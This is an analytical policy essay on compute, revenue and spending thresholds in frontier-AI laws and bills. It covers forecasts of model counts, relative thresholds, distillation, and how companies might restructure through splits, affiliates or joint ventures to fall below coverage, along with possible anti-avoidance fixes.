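*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various training-compute cutoffs by 2028. It starts with the total computing used for AI, which it assumes will grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold past growth in training compute and a 3.4-fold forecast based on chip supply and company spending, with the forecast given three times the weight.

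They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when roughly 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. The largest run's share of the year's training compute varied across simulations, mostly between 5% and 50%. The table gives the median of 1,000 simulations, with the 90% range in brackets.

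| Year | Models above 10^25 by year's end | Models above 10^26 by year's end | Models released that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method by using it to estimate the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. This is a weak check because they had taken the method's trends from the same years. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Its projection is only partly independent of Kumar and Manning's. It starts from investment in the largest computing cluster instead of the world's total computing, but both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database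 of notable models.

Three models above 10^26 are publicly known so far, which matches the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025. Nine more would have to appear to reach the low end for this year. A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain the low count, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, slightly faster than the 2.25-fold growth in the chip-supply forecast that Kumar and Manning used. Developers may have trained many large models without disclosing the compute, or they may have used the extra capacity for experiments, reinforcement learning and answering users. The available figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

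Counting models also overstates the growth in paperwork, because a company publishes one framework for all its covered models. OpenAI and Google trained 14 of the 33 models above 10^25 that Epoch AI listed in mid-2025. Even 81 models above 10^26 might come from a few dozen companies or fewer.

### A cutoff that moves with the largest run

The last column of the forecast is for a relative threshold, which covers any model within some distance of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could fix the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of each period. Developers would then know the threshold before most of the runs it applied to.

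The median estimate of how many models fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays at 14 to 16 a year, while the number above a fixed cutoff keeps climbing. A regulator with a small staff would value that steady count. But the ranges are wide, and the result depends on how many companies can afford to train near the frontier. In Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030, between three and 56 models are within a factor of ten of the largest run.

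The set of covered models can also change suddenly even when the number of covered models is stable. Before xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, so a factor-of-ten rule would have covered anything above 5 × 10^24. Grok 3 used about 4.6 × 10^26. At the next reset, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would all have dropped out, even though the models themselves had not changed.

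A relative threshold also needs a reliable figure for the largest training run. On current public estimates, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, a tenth of Grok 4's compute, and Halden's 3 × 10^26 model would be covered. But if another company has secretly trained a model with ten times Grok 4's compute, the correct threshold is 5 × 10^26 and Halden's model is exempt. Halden has no way to know which threshold is correct.

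### Ability that a compute count misses

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how a stronger model can fall further below a compute cutoff. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had scaled up post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, on a smaller model. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train. If that is right, GPT-5 was probably below 10^26 too. OpenAI would still be a covered developer if it had ever trained a model above that line, but California requires a framework only for a developer's frontier models, so the framework could have left out GPT-5.

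Recent US bills count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but this helps only a little when a modest amount of it produces a large gain in capability. Epoch AI found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months later. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all probably trained with less than 10^25 operations, so even the lower cutoff in the EU's law and Anthropic's proposal would have missed them.

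Reasoning models also perform better when they can use more computing for each question. Suppose Halden's model fails a hacking test when each attempt may use $1 of computing but passes when each may use $1,000. Its training compute is the same in both cases, but its ability depends on how much the person running it spends. A capability test can also miss what the model can do with more computing unless the testers choose a realistic budget. They would need to raise that budget regularly, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

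Distillation can reduce the count further. Ho's review describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger language model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. At the same ratio, a student of Halden's 3 × 10^26 model would need 9 × 10^24 operations, below every cutoff in the laws and bills compared here. If Halden trained the student itself, it would remain a covered developer, but its framework wouldn't have to discuss the student. If a rival bought access to Halden's model and trained a student on its answers, the rival might have no duties. DistilBERT was small by today's standards, and students of frontier models may lose more of the ability needed for long tasks.

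Anthropic's June proposal would require covered developers to watch for unauthorised distillation and report it. This would help an agency find the companies doing the copying, but wouldn't require those companies to publish anything.

### How each design ages

Suppose a company has $700 million in yearly revenue, spends $400 million a year on AI development and uses 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model that can break into hospital networks. Each year afterwards, a different company with the same finances trains a model with the same ability from scratch, using a third as many operations as the year before. The price per operation also falls by a factor of 1.4 each year. The table assumes that each company trains only one model and that 10^26 operations cost $70 million at the start.

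| Year | Operations | Computing cost | State rule and FRONTIER Act | Michigan H.B. 4668 | Anthropic's June proposal | Secure AI Act's capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 × 10^26 | $175 million | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 1 | 8.3 × 10^25 | $42 million | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^25 | $10 million | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
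| 3 | 9.3 × 10^24 | $2.4 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

A cutoff based only on compute works less well over time in two ways. The later companies in the table fall below it, while companies without especially ambitious plans cross it as compute gets cheaper. A run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $9 million by 2030 if prices kept falling 1.4-fold a year.

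Adding a revenue test, as California, New York and Illinois do, prevents most of that over-inclusion. It doesn't reduce under-inclusion, because a company must meet both tests to be covered, so high revenue can't bring a smaller model back under the law. Inflation also lowers the real value of the revenue threshold a little each year, which Anthropic's proposal would correct and the state laws don't.

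Developers can train more dangerous models each year without reaching Michigan's $100 million threshold, because better methods and cheaper computing together make the same budget go 4.2 times further annually. Legislators would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering models of the same ability.

Spending tests are a steadier way to identify the leading companies than model-based tests, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect them to need updating much less often. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so neither is likely to drop below a $1 billion line. Spending tests are worse at covering the companies that follow the leaders. None of the four companies in the table spends $1 billion a year, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold would exempt them all, including the company that first built the model.

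A capability trigger set at a fixed level keeps capturing the same capabilities as training becomes more efficient, which is its main advantage here. But it becomes more expensive to apply, because each fall in the compute needed to reach that level adds developers whose models should be tested. User-count triggers don't depend on training efficiency either, although lower operating costs may let small developers serve many more people.

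Exemptions matter more as training gets cheaper. New York's exclusion for universities matters little while a frontier run costs $70 million. But if training efficiency improves 4.2-fold a year, a model of the same ability would cost about $7 million to train after 19 months, which a well-funded research group could pay. An exemption for open weights would also cover more capable models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

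### Who can change the threshold

Since no fixed figure lasts, a law also needs a procedure for changing it.

| Text | Who can change the thresholds | Can they go down? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An official in the Commerce Department, after a review at least every two years | No |
| Anthropic's June proposal | An agency reviews the criteria at least yearly; the proposal doesn't say who changes them | Not ruled out |
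| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department | Yes, by a new law |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations on the revenue test from the attorney general | Yes, by a new law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress, if it approves the Secretary of Energy's proposal | Yes |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Yes |

H.R. 8094 would also give the job to an agency, the FTC.

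The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act tells the official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, but it only lets the official raise the thresholds. The official must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", the changing cost of training, inflation and the effect on companies. Cheaper hardware and inflation can justify a higher threshold, while algorithmic efficiency usually justifies a lower one. An official who found that 10^25 operations had become enough to build a dangerous model could publish that finding but could not lower the threshold.

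The one-way rule has a reasonable defence, because start-ups below the threshold can be sure that no official will lower it to cover them, and an agency can't expand its own authority without asking Congress. But even the increases the bill allows would be slow, because they can't take effect until 180 days after the final rule. Suppose the first review came two years after enactment and the change took another six months. If training efficiency tripled each year, a given ability would by then need about a sixteenth of the compute it needed at enactment.

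Anthropic's proposal has an earlier review and a lower starting cutoff, 10^25. The lower cutoff provides about two years of extra room if training efficiency triples each year, but less than ten months at MIRI's median rate. The proposal suggests adopting a capability threshold later because compute needs are falling. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, included only a periodic review of the thresholds that determine which companies are covered, with $100 million in annual revenue as one example.

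An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed this power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the removal among several amendments meant to answer opponents' concerns. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits. Removing the attorney general's power leaves more control with elected representatives but makes every update to the law's coverage slower.

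*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended that lawmakers be able to replace the measure itself as well as the number, partly because developers were shifting compute from training to answering questions. None of the US procedures in the table clearly lets an agency replace the measure without new legislation. An agency with the power to raise or lower the number could still address much of the problem if the statute set limits on that power, such as a range from 10^25 to 10^27, and required published test results before any change.

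### A fixed level of danger or a moving frontier

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on which models are dangerous. One view is that any model above a fixed level of ability is dangerous. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models exist, and more people can build such a model every year. On this view, a compute cutoff should fall as training becomes more efficient. The law would also be right to cover the models that growing budgets push above 10^26 operations, since a training run of that size produces a more able model with later methods than it did when the law passed.

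The other view is that the danger lies at the frontier, where models gain abilities that nobody has tested or prepared for. By the time other developers' models reach the same abilities, companies have fixed the software flaws that the first model found, and evaluators know what to look for. The cutoff should then rise as the leading developers advance, and covering the developers behind them wastes their money and regulators' attention. Ball and Ramakrishnan lean toward this view, warning that a cutoff that isn't updated often could divert regulators from the most powerful systems.

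Whether a threshold should move as training becomes more efficient may depend on the type of harm, since defenders can repair software much faster than they can prepare for a new disease. A legislature could use a moving threshold for duties that concern unfamiliar abilities and a fixed capability level for those that concern biological weapons.

Two kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement. Evaluators could give the same dangerous-capability test every year to models of many sizes and record the least training compute used by any model that passes. This would show how quickly training is becoming more efficient for the abilities the laws are about, rather than for general benchmarks. Controlled trials could also test whether amateurs with a two-year-old model still do better at a risky laboratory task than amateurs with only a search engine. If that advantage disappeared as defences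 and public knowledge improved, the case for a threshold that changes over time would be stronger.

Actual harm is the most direct evidence, but little of that evidence is available yet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model. This is consistent with defenders keeping up, but three months is a short time, and a poll of ordinary adults would probably miss a rare, severe attack on a hospital or a power company.

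Incident reports could provide better evidence about where to set the compute cutoff if they covered smaller models. California requires developers to report incidents only for frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and encourages them to report incidents involving other models. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident has the same limit. If a model trained with 10^25 operations helped cause a disaster, its developer might not have to report it, and officials reviewing the cutoff could miss the best evidence that the cutoff was too high.

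## What happens when a company splits or shares the work

A company can change which figures a law counts without changing its models. Suppose Halden has $900 million in yearly revenue and has spent $2.4 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It exceeds both the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold. Its owners then divide it into three equal firms. Three years later, each firm has $300 million in yearly revenue, has spent $800 million on AI development over the past 36 months, and has trained its own model with more than 10^26 operations. None exceeds either threshold on its own.

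Each of the three firms would still have the lighter duties of a frontier developer, but none would have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor unless the law adds their figures together.

### What the texts add together

Like California and New York, Illinois adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own and leaves "control" undefined. If the same founder controls all three Halden firms, each counts as having $900 million in revenue and must publish a framework.

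The Great American AI Act draft also counts affiliates' revenue, and the FRONTIER Act counts both their revenue and their spending.

None of the three texts combines affiliates' training compute. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself trained, or initiated the training of, a model above 10^26 operations. If just one of the three Halden firms had done so, only that firm would have to publish a framework. This is reasonable, since the other two would have no frontier model to write about.

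### Control "through an intermediary"

The standard definition of an affiliate in US securities law is in Rule 405 under the Securities Act of 1933. It covers a person that controls another "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries", is controlled by the other, or is under common control with it. The Illinois General Assembly uses nearly the same words but puts the comma after "indirectly". A company might argue that this makes an intermediary necessary for every affiliation, but then the word "directly" would have no effect.

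The federal texts omit the word "directly" from their definitions of an affiliate. The FRONTIER Act text dated July 22, the day before Representative Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another entity "through an intermediary", is controlled by it through "such intermediary", or is under common control with it through "such intermediary". The June draft of the Great American AI Act, also from the House, has the same wording.

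Read literally, these definitions omit a company that owns another with nothing in between. The table shows the effect on the three Halden firms.

| Who owns the three firms | Illinois | Federal texts, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| One founder owns each firm directly | Counted together | Counted separately |
| One founder owns a holding company, which owns all three | Counted together | Counted together |
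| Firm A owns firm B, which owns firm C | Counted together | A and C counted together, B alone |
| Three unrelated groups of investors | Counted separately | Counted separately |

The literal reading gives strange results. The simplest way of owning three firms would avoid the duty to publish a framework, but adding a holding company would restore it. In the third row, firms A and C would have to publish frameworks, but the firm between them would not.

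A court would have good reasons to reject that reading. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the tiers as "measured with affiliates" and mentions no exception for direct ownership. The bill also makes emergency orders binding on "each affiliate" of a developer, and it would be odd for that phrase to leave out the developer's own subsidiaries. But courts usually start with a statute's text, and a company could also argue that judges should read an unclear law narrowly when it carries penalties of up to $1 million a day. The sponsors could fix this by copying the securities rule.

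### A trainer with no sales and a seller that trained nothing

Halden could instead split into one company that trains the models and another that sells them and earns the $900 million. The seller isn't a frontier developer because it has trained nothing, and the trainer has no sales of its own.

If the seller owns the trainer, Illinois adds the $900 million to the trainer's revenue, and the trainer must publish a framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, the trainer's $2.4 billion meets the spending requirement, but the trainer also needs more than $50 million in revenue over 36 months. Because the word "directly" is missing from the Act's definition of an affiliate, under a literal reading a seller that owns all the trainer's shares isn't its affiliate, so an ordinary parent and subsidiary would have no framework duty.

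Suppose instead that the two companies have different owners. The trainer still needs about $800 million a year. If the seller pays this as a licence fee, it counts as revenue, and the trainer meets the $500 million test by itself. It would meet the FRONTIER Act's revenue test within a month. To keep the trainer's revenue low, the seller would have to provide the money as an investment or a loan, or pay the trainer's bills directly. An investment of that size would normally buy a large stake, which again raises the question of whether the seller controls the trainer.

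Illinois's Act could still cover this arrangement through two phrases it shares with New York's. A seller that orders and pays for a training run might count as having initiated it. The attorney general could also argue that the trainer and the seller are a "group of persons acting in concert", which would make them one developer with $900 million in revenue. That argument has no obvious limit, because any two companies with a long-term contract act together to some extent. The FRONTIER Act also covers an entity that initiates training, but it doesn't define "entity" and mentions people acting in concert only in its section on emergency orders.

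### How merger and banking law define control

Most arrangements between AI developers and their investors fall short of outright ownership, so the lack of a definition of control matters a great deal. The securities rule defines control broadly, as the power to direct a company's management and policies through voting shares, contracts or other means. That definition is flexible, but applying it depends on the facts of each case, and lawyers can easily disagree about the result.

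US merger law is more precise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, and the Act's rules define which companies belong to the same group. One company controls another if it holds at least 50% of the voting shares or has a contractual right to name at least half of the directors. It controls a partnership or similar business if it has a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the business closes.

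The Bank Holding Company Act sets a much lower threshold for control. A company controls a bank if it holds 25% of any class of voting shares or controls the election of most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find, after offering a hearing, that a company with a smaller stake exercises a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies. The law presumes that a company with less than 5% of the voting shares does not control the bank. Under its 2020 rules, the Federal Reserve also considers how many directors the investor chooses and how much business the two companies do together.

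The next table shows how both definitions would apply to a stake that Halden might hold in a separate training company if Halden had no right to name half of the directors.

| Halden's share of the votes | Merger-notification rules | Bank holding company law |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Control | Control |
| 30% | No control | Control |
| 15%, with Halden supplying all the computing | No control | The Federal Reserve could find control |
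| 4% | No control | Presumed not to control |

Under the merger rule, a company can know exactly whether it is covered, but Halden could avoid coverage by stopping at 49%. The banking rule would cover that arrangement, but it would also burden some start-ups. If a technology company with $100 billion in revenue bought 25% of a 30-person laboratory, the laboratory would immediately meet any revenue test and would have to publish a framework as soon as it trained a model above 10^26 operations. The "controlling influence" test also requires officials who can study each relationship. The Federal Reserve has such officials, but a state attorney general's office mostly doesn't.

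Legislators could combine the two definitions. A stake of 50% would always count as control, and a stake of 25% or more would count if the investor also supplied most of the laboratory's computing or sold most of its products, unless the laboratory showed that it made its own decisions. Ordinary investors could then hold 30% of a start-up without making it a covered developer.

### Joint ventures and cloud partners

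Suppose Halden and another company, each with $400 million in yearly revenue, set up a joint venture to train a frontier model, and each owns half. Illinois lists joint ventures among the persons that can be developers, so the venture can be a frontier developer itself. Whether it must publish a framework depends on who controls it. Under the merger rule, both owners do, so their revenue counts along with the venture's, for a total of at least $800 million. Under the securities rule, each owner might argue that it doesn't control the venture because it can block decisions but not direct them. If that argument succeeded, only the venture's own revenue would count.

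With four owners at 25% each, the merger rule would find no controlling owner, and the banking rule would find four.

A spending test depends less on these distinctions. If the venture itself spends $1.2 billion on AI development over three years, it meets the FRONTIER Act's spending figure whoever its owners are. It could still be exempt if it sells nothing, because money from owners normally isn't revenue.

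A cloud partner can pay for a developer's computing without owning a stake in the developer. Suppose Halden spends $900 million over 36 months on staff, data and security. A cloud company trains the model on its own chips at its own expense, a contribution worth $700 million, in return for the right to sell the finished model. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts that the developer and its affiliates have "paid or incurred", so Halden falls short of the $1 billion threshold even though the project used $1.6 billion of resources. The cloud company spends more than enough to meet the threshold, but it is a frontier developer only if it has trained a frontier model or initiated the training of one.

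Officials could argue that the cloud company initiated the training, or that the sales rights Halden gave up are a cost it incurred, but neither argument is certain to succeed. The question doesn't arise under Michigan's H.B. 4668, which values the computing used to develop a model at market prices, whoever pays for it. The FRONTIER Act could do the same for donated or shared computing and keep its present rule for everything else.

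### Building on another company's model

Companies can also work on the same model one after another. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Halden, which has no connection with the laboratory, downloads the model and trains it with another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company performed that many.

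The laboratory is below the cutoff because it doesn't have to count Halden's changes. Halden's position is less clear. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act include the "original training run" in the total but don't specify who must have carried it out. If anyone's run counts, Halden has trained a frontier model. If only Halden's own computing counts, its total is 2 × 10^25, far below the cutoff. The Great American AI Act draft counts changes by "the developer of such model", which leaves open whether Halden became the developer by improving the model.

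If each company's computing were counted separately, one company could train a model to just short of 10^26 operations and another could finish training it, and neither would be covered. Counting everyone's computing would close that gap, but it could also cover far too many companies. For example, if a bank with $2 billion in revenue downloaded a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tuned it on its customer-service records, the bank might have to publish a framework about biological weapons, because the original run alone exceeds the cutoff. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "other substantial modification" suggests that minor fine-tuning shouldn't count, but the bill doesn't say how much computing makes a modification substantial.

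South Korea's draft notice would make Halden responsible, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could cover the bank if its fine-tuning were substantial. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Halden's reinforcement learning used 22%, so it would not meet that threshold, and the bank's fine-tuning would fall far below it.

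The one-third rule is easy to apply when the original developer has disclosed its compute. But like any compute count, it can miss large gains in ability. To catch these, legislators could use the rule for most companies and add a capability trigger for those whose modifications give a model dangerous abilities the original lacked.

In distillation, the second company trains its model on the outputs of the first company's model and never handles its weights, so the two companies are further apart. New York dropped its early clause on distilled models, and the FRONTIER Act covers them only after an emergency. Unless it provides otherwise, an order suspending a model also applies to any model that someone later trains "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs. The sponsors could use similar wording in the definition of a frontier model, at least for models that a developer's affiliates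 distil.

### A new company with no history

The revenue and spending tests count past amounts, so a company could avoid them by moving its work to a new one. Suppose that, several years after the FRONTIER Act becomes law, Halden transfers its researchers, chips and models to a newly formed company on January 1, and Halden's owners sell that company to unrelated investors. Halden incurred the $2.4 billion, so the new company's count starts at zero.

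If the new company has enough revenue and keeps spending at Halden's rate of about $67 million a month, its spending reaches $1 billion after 15 months. It then has 90 days to publish a framework, so the same team could work for about 18 months without one. Under Illinois's test, the new company would be exempt until the following January because it had no revenue in the preceding calendar year.

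The FRONTIER Act deals with this problem only in its section on emergency orders, which bind a developer's "successors and assigns", meaning companies that take over its business or its rights. The coverage tiers contain no such language. A court might treat the new company as the old one under another name, especially if the managers and investors were the same, but adding successors to the definition would settle the matter. The bill requires a covered developer to renew its registration when it transfers a frontier model, so officials would at least have a reason to ask who received it.

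Neither federal text sets the date for deciding who counts as an affiliate. If Halden sells a laboratory in June, it is unclear whether Halden's revenue from the previous year still counts towards the laboratory's total. Counting every company that was an affiliate at any time during the look-back period would prevent a quick sale from ending the duty, but it would also keep a small laboratory covered for a while after it separated from a rich parent.

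### Whether courts could stop a sham split

Many of these gaps would matter less if courts could disregard sham corporate structures. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that developers might split their research spending among several companies to stay below a threshold, and point to four legal doctrines that address similar tricks. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a sham company, making its owners pay its debts. Bankruptcy courts can combine the assets and debts of related companies. Labor law has an "integrated enterprise" test, and banking law has tests of common control.

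Two of these doctrines concern who pays a debt, so they fit a coverage threshold poorly. The labor test fits much better. US employment statutes often exempt small employers, and an owner could try to stay exempt by dividing the staff among several companies. Courts therefore ask whether the companies share management, operations, control of labor relations and ownership, and if so, count all their employees together. A court could similarly ask whether the three Halden firms share directors, researchers, chips and owners. But judges developed the labor test for employment statutes, so a law on AI developers would be safer if it adopted the test explicitly.

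Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. This is convincing for the largest developers. If OpenAI became ten companies, people would notice, and most of the ten would probably still be over the thresholds. A company just above a threshold is a harder case, since it attracts less attention and needs only a small change to fall below it. Officials could learn that two firms share an owner from the lists of major owners that Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require, but only companies that are already covered have to file them.

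Developers have a fairly weak incentive to split if their only duty is to publish a framework. A framework costs a few million dollars, while splitting a laboratory means breaking up its research team and computing. The incentive grows as the duties become heavier. A developer with $24 billion in spending and $15 billion in revenue over 36 months would be in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, where a licensed organisation judges its precautions. If it split into three equal, independent companies, each would have $8 billion in spending and fall into the middle tier.

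Ball and Ramakrishnan describe evasion as a possibility but give no example of an AI developer that has split itself to avoid a threshold. There has been little time for one to appear, because California's requirement to publish a framework took effect only in January 2026, New York's and Illinois's haven't taken effect, and Congress hasn't passed the federal bills. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a company had split to avoid a threshold, because companies often reorganise for tax, investment and legal reasons.

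### Adding an anti-avoidance clause

Neither the Illinois Act nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act has a general rule against arrangements meant to avoid its thresholds. Under the merger-notification rules, by contrast, if companies use a transaction or other device to avoid having to notify the agencies, officials disregard it and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

A similar clause in a framework law would cover arrangements that the law's definitions miss. Suppose Halden's founder sold two of the three firms to friends for a token price and kept an option to buy them back. The founder would no longer own those two firms and might not control them under a 50% rule. Under an anti-avoidance clause, the attorney general could use the price, the timing and the option to show that the sale was meant to avoid the duty, and a court would then treat the three firms as one developer.

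Purpose is hard to prove. Halden could reply that it sold the firms to raise money or to settle a dispute between its owners, and both explanations might be partly true. A clause that applied whenever avoidance was one of several purposes would worry companies with honest reasons to reorganise, while a clause that applied only when avoidance was the sole purpose would almost never be used. Tax statutes often use a middle standard, which applies if avoidance was a "principal purpose". A legislature could adopt that standard and let companies ask in advance whether officials would treat a planned sale as avoidance. It would still need a clear affiliate definition for ordinary cases, since a purpose clause wouldn't cover a parent that has owned its subsidiary for ten years and didn't buy it to avoid the law.
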